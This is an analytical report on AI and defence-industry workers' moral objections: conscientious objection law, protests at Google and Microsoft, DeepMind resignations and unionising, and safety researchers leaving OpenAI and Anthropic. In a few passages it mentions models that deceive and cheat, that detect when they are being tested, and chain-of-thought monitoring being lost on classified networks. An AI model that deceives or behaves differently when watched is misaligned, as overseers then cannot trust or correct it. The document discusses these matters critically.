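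To qualify as a conscientious objector, a service member must have a sincere and fixed objection to taking part in "war in any form", or to bearing arms. The objection must come from religious belief or from moral convictions held just as strongly, and it must normally have developed after the person joined. The applicant writes a detailed statement and has interviews with a chaplain and a mental health professional. An investigating officer then holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the service's headquarters usually decides. Successful applicants receive either a discharge or duties that don't involve combat.

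The words "in any form" rule out most objections to a single war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against two men who refused to fight in Vietnam but did not oppose all wars. The majority feared that officials could not fairly distinguish conscientious objection to a particular war from political disagreement with it. In 2002, Israel's High Court also declined to recognise selective refusal.

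An objection to one weapon or computer system faces the same difficulty. An officer who refuses to work with Maven but would approve the same target from a paper file objects to a method of fighting, not to all war. The officer could qualify as a conscientious objector if the experience had turned them against all war. Otherwise they can ask for another post, leave when their term of service ends, or disobey and risk a court-martial.

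American service members must also refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to bomb a school they know is full of children. This duty applies to a single strike, so it suits a targeting officer better than conscientious objector status does. But it depends on what the officer knows. If superiors had already dismissed the warnings, a reviewer who opened the Minab file would have seen the target identified as a naval base.

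## Google and Microsoft staff who opposed military contracts

A software engineer who objects to a military contract can resign without risking a court-martial. She can also object to only one war or one customer, which would not qualify an American officer as a conscientious objector. But she works much further from a strike than an officer does, and hospitals and advertisers may use the same software. Since 2018, staff at Google and Microsoft have tried several times to stop their companies' military contracts. They won at Google in 2018, got part of what they wanted at Microsoft in 2025, and lost at Google in April 2026.

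### Maven in 2018

Like the crowd workers who labelled satellite images for Project Maven, many Google engineers did not know about the project at first. Some read about it in the press in early 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (In These Times, *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, 2026). About a dozen people resigned.

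In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following year. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles and its lack of some required security certifications.

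The protest succeeded within months, but Maven was a small contract for Google to give up. It was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, although internal emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year. The protest ended only Google's part in the project. Other companies took over the work, and American forces later used Maven in the war on Iran.

### Dismissals over Israel

Google kept the Project Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, despite employee protests. Computer Weekly reports that under the contract, Google and Amazon gave Israel access to cloud computing and AI tools during its campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. Israel's finance ministry had said in 2021 that the terms did not let the companies cut off services because of a boycott, so Google might have found it hard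 to leave even if it had wanted to.

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021, believing it was one of the less harmful big technology companies. He worked on Azure, its cloud service, and told In These Times that he was horrified to learn that the Israeli military was using it. He helped start a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid and organised a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024. He says Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. Microsoft dismissed several more protesters in 2025, including people who interrupted company events and others who occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

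In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft ordered a second review. In September it withdrew some storage and AI services from the unit, and its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

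The protesters had campaigned for more than a year with little visible effect, while the press report got a result in seven weeks. The protests may still have helped. The reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on people inside the company, and managers who had already dealt with a year of protests may have taken the story more seriously. But the journalists supplied evidence that a customer had broken an existing Microsoft rule, which a sit-in could not do.

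### The Pentagon deal of April 2026

Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

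On 27 April, hundreds of Google staff sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work. They wrote that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work within hours, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. By then, more than 600 people had signed the letter.

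The Pentagon may now use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block something lawful the government wants to do. He said OpenAI's deal seemed to include at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the deal.

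### What Turner tried

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had spent two months trying to prevent this. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes in unusual detail what happened to his objection inside the company. His campaign began in January, after immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. He guessed that Google would not mind losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen to ten people it could not easily replace, or even to one.

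Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, had publicly criticised the immigration raids. In 2018 he had also signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Turner wrote to him about the immigration contracts, Dean suggested emailing Pichai and the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did so and got no reply.

In late February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, Turner posted a warning in a DeepMind discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed the company disapproved of organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. About 250 people then signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

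Dean did take one public step by signing an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Turner had recruited him and seven of the other DeepMind staff who signed. The *New York Times* later reported that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, since the company had already withdrawn from Maven. Turner also asked Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, but they did not, although Microsoft filed one.

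Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, but persuaded none of them. He then used his holiday to draft 25 pages of contract terms, including limits on autonomous targeting and surveillance, and a review body that the chief scientist would appoint. The company could overrule the body, but would have to disclose any such decisions to its AI staff once a year. Turner met Dean for lunch in March and proposed that Dean lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not revealed what else they discussed.

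On 1 April Turner sent the draft to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the draft but said an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see it again, but they did not reply. Shortly before the deal he signed the letter to Pichai with the others. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed.

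Hardly anyone rejected Turner's proposal. Dean referred him to three executives, Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, and they referred him to their juniors. The draft ended up with people who had no power to adopt it, even if they admired it. This is the problem of many hands as experienced by someone looking for the person who can decide. It may also have been ordinary corporate slowness, since a company of Google's size can't have its lawyers fully review every scientist's proposed contract terms in three weeks.

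Turner left on 9 June without another job. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he concludes that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. He guesses that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit.

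That inference is weak. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his own terms, so Dean might have made a threat that failed and left no trace in the contract. The better argument for Turner's view is that OpenAI seems to have got some wording that Google did not. Dean left Google in August, the same day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) points to more ordinary troubles at DeepMind.

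### Why 2018 was different

Far fewer people protested in 2026 than in 2018. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and about one in 21 signed the Maven letter. By early May 2026, about a thousand people had signed the letter about the Pentagon, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. That was about one in 190 of the roughly 190,000 people the company employed at the end of 2025. Some colleagues had not heard of the letter, or even of the deal. But the number of protesters alone can't explain the results. Many of the signatories in 2026 were AI researchers, who are harder to replace than most staff, and Microsoft made some concessions in 2025 to a campaign that was small compared with the one over Maven.

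Former and current employees told Nolan that they had lost bargaining power because layoffs had made people more cautious and companies hoped AI would replace some engineers. One person who had resigned over Maven said that Google had also learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner's use of heart reactions shows that determined employees could still find each other, but he reached hundreds of colleagues, while the Maven organisers had reached thousands.

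Secrecy probably mattered more. The Maven protesters had about three months between the first press reports and Google's decision, and the contract was already running, so they could ask the company to let it lapse. In 2026 the letter arrived on the day Google signed. The deal covers classified networks, so staff may never learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Reporters found that Unit 8200 had broken Microsoft's terms. Google's terms allow any lawful use of Gemini, and only a leak of secret documents would reveal an unlawful one.

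Competition had changed too. In 2018 Google could give up Maven and lose only a small contract. By the time of the 2026 protest, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to them. The treatment of Anthropic showed that a company that refused could lose far more than the contract. Google's managers also no longer seemed embarrassed by military work. They told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to.

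All of these changed at once, so nobody can say which was decisive. The cases suggest that protest works best when the company has little to lose by dropping the contract or when someone can prove that the customer has broken a rule. Neither was true of the Pentagon deal. Internal review can still stop a narrower project, and Turner notes that Google dropped a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. Reviewers can recognise a drone weapon in a proposal, but they have no particular use to assess when a contract allows any lawful use.

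### Liguori's sick leave and resignation

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in London in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power more efficiently through electricity grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

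She stopped work privately, like the labeller who skips a photograph. Unless she explained why, the company would have a record only of sick leave and then holiday. Her resignation was much harder to misread. In a letter to colleagues she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit society overall. She wrote that AI that helped to cut waste and protect ecosystems belonged to a "fantasy world". She told Biddle that she could not keep working for a company that would help to kill people.

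She also published the terms of her employment. DeepMind's contract for researchers barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The clause would have kept anyone who resigned on principle from publicly explaining why. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported in November that staff in London were increasingly frustrated by such restrictions. The company is now seeking to amend the clause retroactively, so Liguori's departure may have made it safer for others to speak, though it has not affected the Pentagon deal.

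Liguori's and Turner's accounts are closer to moral injury than most of the testimony from moderators. Liguori said she was too ashamed to work for Google and had lost all motivation. Turner wrote that after the deal he "just couldn't do any more work". Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind scientist, said he was "incredibly ashamed". They also had grounds to feel betrayed in Shay's sense. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding, according to Hassabis, that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. DeepMind also signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

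No researcher has assessed any of these workers for moral injury, and shame about an employer can pass once a person leaves. Liguori resigned nearly six months after her sick leave, which suggests that her distress was not brief. But it did not disable her, since she was active in a union campaign during those months and ran her own public campaign after resigning. Turner's situation fits moral distress at least as well as moral injury, since he knew what he wanted the company to do but could not make it happen. Kirsch was still at DeepMind in July, when Turner published his essay. A person can be ashamed of a company's decision and stay, either to change it or because leaving would change nothing.

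### A union and a right to refuse

Turner looked for one person with enough power, while staff in London tried to gain power collectively. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition for the union, which would give it the right to negotiate with management on behalf of the staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that employees in general had not voted. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also reports the 98% but doesn't give the number of voters. The figure shows agreement among the members, which is unsurprising because they had joined the union largely over concerns about military contracts.

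They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The union spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn in December that a strike was not close.

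Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to a state committee that can force an employer to recognise them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

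At the start of December, about 1,200 London staff were soon to vote in a union ballot. The union needed a majority of the votes cast to win. The organisers hoped for a turnout above 50%, and at exactly 50% they would need 301 votes, about a quarter of the office. Google has meanwhile agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new law on workplace access, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

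Winning union recognition would not settle whether the staff can bargain about weapons. Google argues that they could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday but not over which contracts the company accepts. It has a point, because British law normally limits bargaining to pay, hours and holidays when the state committee forces an employer to recognise a union. The two sides can agree to discuss more, so the right to refuse would depend on how badly Google wanted to avoid a dispute.

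Google might badly want to keep its DeepMind researchers. Steinhorn, who writes sympathetically about the union, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. This seems to contradict what employees told Nolan about lost bargaining power, but a few hundred specialists in London can be scarce even when Google's ordinary engineers are not. The organisers want to act before the company can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

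An individual right to refuse would do more for the employee than for the people she is worried about. If one engineer declines to adapt Gemini for a weapons project, Google can usually ask another. But the engineer would no longer have to choose between her conscience and her salary. The right would also create a record of refusals, which managers might otherwise mistake for sick leave. A research strike, by contrast, could put real pressure on the company, but each participant risks losing pay and perhaps a career.

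It is harder to decide what counts as contributing to military work. Kauffman's tick box for weapons work would suit annotators, because their work comes in separate tasks, but most people at DeepMind have no military task to decline.

### Where responsibility goes in a general-purpose model

A researcher who improves Gemini's ability to read images improves it for both a radiologist checking a scan and an analyst looking for missile launchers. She may have no separate military version to refuse to work on. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things he had pushed to improve might now harm people "with not enough oversight".

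David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied this kind of difficulty in a 2023 paper on "dislocated accountabilities". They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Modern AI systems contain many ready-made pieces of software, and someone who writes one piece may never meet the people who use the final product. The interviewees often thought that the questions in ethical guidelines, such as who a system might harm, were for someone before or after them in an imagined supply chain to answer. Developers can write a piece of software without knowing what the other pieces are for, which makes it useful but also lets them stop asking what the others are for.

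Widder and Nafus argued that checklists fail because they assume one person can know and control a whole system. They proposed that people start from their obligations to those next to them in the supply chain, rather than try to foresee everything. For a DeepMind researcher, that might mean asking the sales team what limits it had put in a contract. Turner did roughly this, and the limits turned out not to be binding.

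In another study, published in 2023, Widder and other colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners' ethical concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited what they could do about these concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. The researchers concluded that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as training to notice them. This supports the case for a union, though a survey about ethical concerns will tend to reach the people who are most worried.

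Newer interviews show the same uncertainty about responsibility. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, about how they made sense of the technology. Deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society was one of four recurring difficulties, along with keeping up with news, talking to people outside one's own group and weighing competing goals. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) reports interviews with nine practitioners about biased AI systems. They described deadlines and vague policies that gradually weakened their intention to design responsibly, and ethical standards that employers seldom enforced. Nine interviews about bias don't show how weapons researchers feel, but the gradual loss of resolve could be an alternative to moral injury, because someone who slowly stops asking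 what the work is for may never feel guilty about it.

Thompson allowed two excuses, ignorance and compulsion. After April 2026, DeepMind staff could no longer plead complete ignorance. A researcher there does not know whether Gemini has helped to select a particular building as a target, but she knows that the Pentagon may use it for any lawful purpose. Compulsion is also a poor excuse for someone whom several other companies would hire, although a visa or a sick relative can make leaving much harder. Turner writes more bluntly that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is right about the decision to stay, but it exaggerates any one researcher's share of the responsibility, since the executives chose the terms and the Pentagon chooses the targets.

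Google's lack of access to the classified network also creates a safety problem. Developers look for deception in a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects that nobody trained to do this will be reading it there, since Google's specialists can't see it and military staff may not have the skills. If he is right, the deal removes a human check that did not depend on anyone's conscience and that a staff protest could not replace.

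### The case for taking the contract

A defender of the deal can argue that elected governments should decide which military tools a country has. Voters choose the government, Congress and the courts can restrain it, and it is accountable for its wars in a way that a research laboratory is not. If a few hundred well-paid engineers could make these decisions, they would hold a power that nobody gave them. The Maven protesters asked Pichai to end a lawful programme rather than asking an elected body to review it. A defender could ask people who support that protest whether they would also support engineers who blocked air defences for Ukraine because they disapproved of the war there.

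Defenders of military contracts can add that defence is a moral duty. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible. Both work for Palantir, which profits from Maven, but the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. People who refuse all military work still rely on others to protect them. Hassabis has similarly said that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Most of the drone crew members Peter Lee interviewed believed they were saving lives, and some of them were probably right.

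Refusal may also hand the work to a less careful company. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did. Suppose Google's model would misidentify two sites in every 100 it recommended, and its replacement would misidentify four. If Google refused and nothing else changed, 1,000 recommendations would contain 40 mistakes instead of 20. To do any good, the refusal would have to reduce the number of recommendations by more than half or persuade the government to accept safer terms. Thompson argues that "someone else would have done it" does not clear anybody of blame, but people at 20 more sites would still be put at risk.

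This last argument is strong only if the careful company stays careful. Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, both judged from the available evidence that Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. A better model might still make fewer mistakes, but Google gave up most of its power to object if someone misused the model. The executives who stayed to influence such decisions have not secured a binding limit. Turner also thinks that if Google had shown its independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have left the Pentagon with fewer companies to turn to.

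The argument from democracy is better but incomplete. Critics of the deal say the law has not kept up with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Congress could forbid this, but until it does, "any lawful purpose" includes uses voters have never been asked about. A company that declines to sell also doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere or building its own system. When Anthropic declined, the Pentagon did more than look elsewhere, and a federal judge called its response "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

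These arguments are weak against the London staff's most modest demand, a personal right to refuse the work. An engineer who used it would not be setting defence policy, because the contract would go ahead without her. Colleagues who think defence is a duty could do the work, and Google would remain the supplier. The arguments are much stronger against a strike meant to end the contract for everyone. A defender of the deal could therefore accept the right to refuse, while the protesters who most want to stop the contract have reason to think it too weak.

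## Researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic to warn the public

Researchers who have left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety mostly warn that AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Building such systems is legal. The harm these researchers fear hasn't happened, whereas the protesters at Google and Microsoft could name a customer and say what it was doing. Some of the researchers took their jobs to make AI safer and later came to fear that their employers were making the danger worse.

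Moral injury fits this situation badly. Litz's definition starts from an event that has already happened, while the one these researchers fear is still in the future. A labeller may one day learn that the boxes she drew went to an air force, but a researcher who helps to train a model can't look up whether she has contributed to a catastrophe. These researchers' statements about their own responsibility show how they see it, but are not evidence that they are injured.

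### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance, and quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he valued his equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

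Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal activity. They asked AI companies to drop bans on criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators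 and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also had an anonymous hotline for staff, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but the signatories wanted more than an internal hotline.

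Platformer was sympathetic but found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of detail. OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism but kept the duty of confidentiality, so a former employee who called the company reckless still could not describe the unreleased model that had made him think so.

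### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He said he had noticed this in himself, in society at large, and in the company, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

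In the letter, Sharma doesn't accuse anyone of a particular act. He also doesn't make clear which pressures he meant or what giving in to them had involved. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he thought the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and he planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, was much more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because users had confided in it and she expected the revenue to tempt the company to break its own rules. Outsiders can check her prediction against how OpenAI handles the advertisements.

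### Coxon's four months

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months of them at Anthropic. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before his equity there would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI.

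Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post in which he also wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

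Coxon's complaint was largely about what he expected to happen. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was also worried that models now often detect when someone is testing them. Gizmodo described the reaction to his posts as baffling, since Coxon acknowledged that he had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

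Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

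Hubinger agreed about the danger but did not endorse Coxon's view that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. His ten-year timeframe extends well past the end of the decade, the date in Coxon's post, and his 10% is a personal estimate. Machine learning researchers gave similar answers in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI. Other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, have called such fears overblown.

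### The case for staying

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest defence of working at such a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can develop and publish better safeguards. It can also attract good staff, which pushes rivals to copy it. He thinks Anthropic can therefore make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first.

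Amodei says that his company's participation makes the outcome better, which is a stronger claim than the excuse that someone else would have done it. Whether he is right depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field, which leaves less time for safety work.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without the careful company. If the company joins, it has a one in three chance of building the decisive system, and its system would be half as dangerous as a rival's. The risk then falls to about 8.3%. But if the extra competition makes every company's system more than 20% more dangerous, joining increases the risk overall. If rivals also copy enough good practice to make their own systems 10% safer, competition would have to add about 30% to the danger before joining did net harm. People who agree on every fact about Anthropic's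 conduct can therefore disagree about whether it should exist, because they estimate these numbers differently.

Another reason for staying is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his earlier essay from September, Amodei (2026) compares trying to solve alignment using the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. Most of this work requires access to the models, and the best access is inside the companies.

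Staff can also value the work they did without thinking they should have stayed. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had "probably made a positive difference" at the company and regretted only that he had not left sooner.

An argument that Anthropic should exist doesn't automatically justify each employee's decision to stay. Sharma worked on safeguards, so the company's safety work lost something when he left. Coxon worked on making models more capable. If he was right about the race, staying would mostly have sped up AI development, which Amodei considers a downside, though Anthropic can hire almost anyone and would probably have replaced him soon.

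### The case for leaving

Coxon resigned mainly because he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build systems that improve themselves, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. He did not claim that his absence would slow anyone down. He asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'". Some participants in the Bonn mouse experiment had also refused, although they were sure that refusing would achieve nothing.

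But Coxon also hoped to change the outcome. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he wanted other researchers to call for different conditions, and suggested that avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. If enough researchers acted together, companies could no longer simply replace them with one another.

Another reason to resign is to speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk openly about the risks of AI. This reason mattered a lot for OpenAI staff in 2024, since criticism could cost them their equity. It applies less clearly at Anthropic in 2026, where Hubinger could say that his employer had no plan for superintelligence and keep his job. But Hubinger's view is close to what Anthropic's founders have said for years. A harder test of the freedom to speak there would be an employee publicly accusing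 a named executive of hiding a particular failure.

Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was fit to publish. In reply to Goldman, OpenAI repeated what it had said about the open letter.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

Researchers who stay have strong reasons to find good arguments for staying. The work is interesting and their friends do it too. When Coxon left, both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Kokotajlo was not surprised that AI companies conclude humanity would be best off if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

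This is a good reason to check the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A surgeon also profits from believing that patients need surgery, and many patients do need it. People can also rationalise leaving. An exhausted person may prefer to call quitting an act of conscience, and someone who wants to avoid complicity may overlook that a less scrupulous person will take over the work.

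Hubinger's post alone can't show whether he stays because he might help solve the problem or because he could not bear to leave. In Bonn, Falk and his co-workers checked for self-serving beliefs by also questioning outsiders who had no money to gain. Someone could do the same here by asking researchers with similar expertise, but no equity or job at a leading company, whether a careful company reduces the total risk. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who think it doesn't are less likely to apply to Anthropic.

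It would also help if people wrote down beforehand what would make them leave. Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on a belief, which can shift. A promise to stop if outside testers found a particular kind of deception in a model would be much harder to reinterpret later. A researcher could privately record her own condition for leaving in a dated note to a friend. If the condition were met and she stayed, the friend would know that her reasons had changed.

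How a researcher uses her influence is also evidence of why she stays. If she says she stays to improve decisions, she should sometimes be able to name one she tried to improve. Alex Turner could have named several before he left DeepMind, though the one he cared about most went against him. If she goes years without trying, influence probably isn't her real reason for staying.

### Attention and change

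Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew about 6.1 million views. Sharma's letter had roughly a million views in its first two days.

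Much of the difference probably had little to do with the strength of Coxon's case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that most Americans had turned against new data centres by then, so the public was readier to listen. He also describes how a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Support from Hubinger and others at Anthropic must have helped too, and it makes Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs more credible, which the number of views does not.

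The narrowest complaint led to the clearest change in company policy. OpenAI dropped its threat to people's equity before the open letter appeared, after Kokotajlo had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and Vox had published the terms. The journalists had documents, and OpenAI could fix the problem without giving up much. Microsoft's partial retreat over Israeli surveillance followed a similar pattern. Slowing down would require a company to give up far more, and no leaked document can show that it has failed to do so.

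Safety staffing at OpenAI fell in 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI remained by August. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he left, although some of its members found similar work elsewhere in the company. It also created a safety committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Also in 2024, it set up a small team to keep the company true to its mission, which it dissolved in February 2026, the same week Sharma left Anthropic. Sharma's resignation does not seem to have changed any policy.

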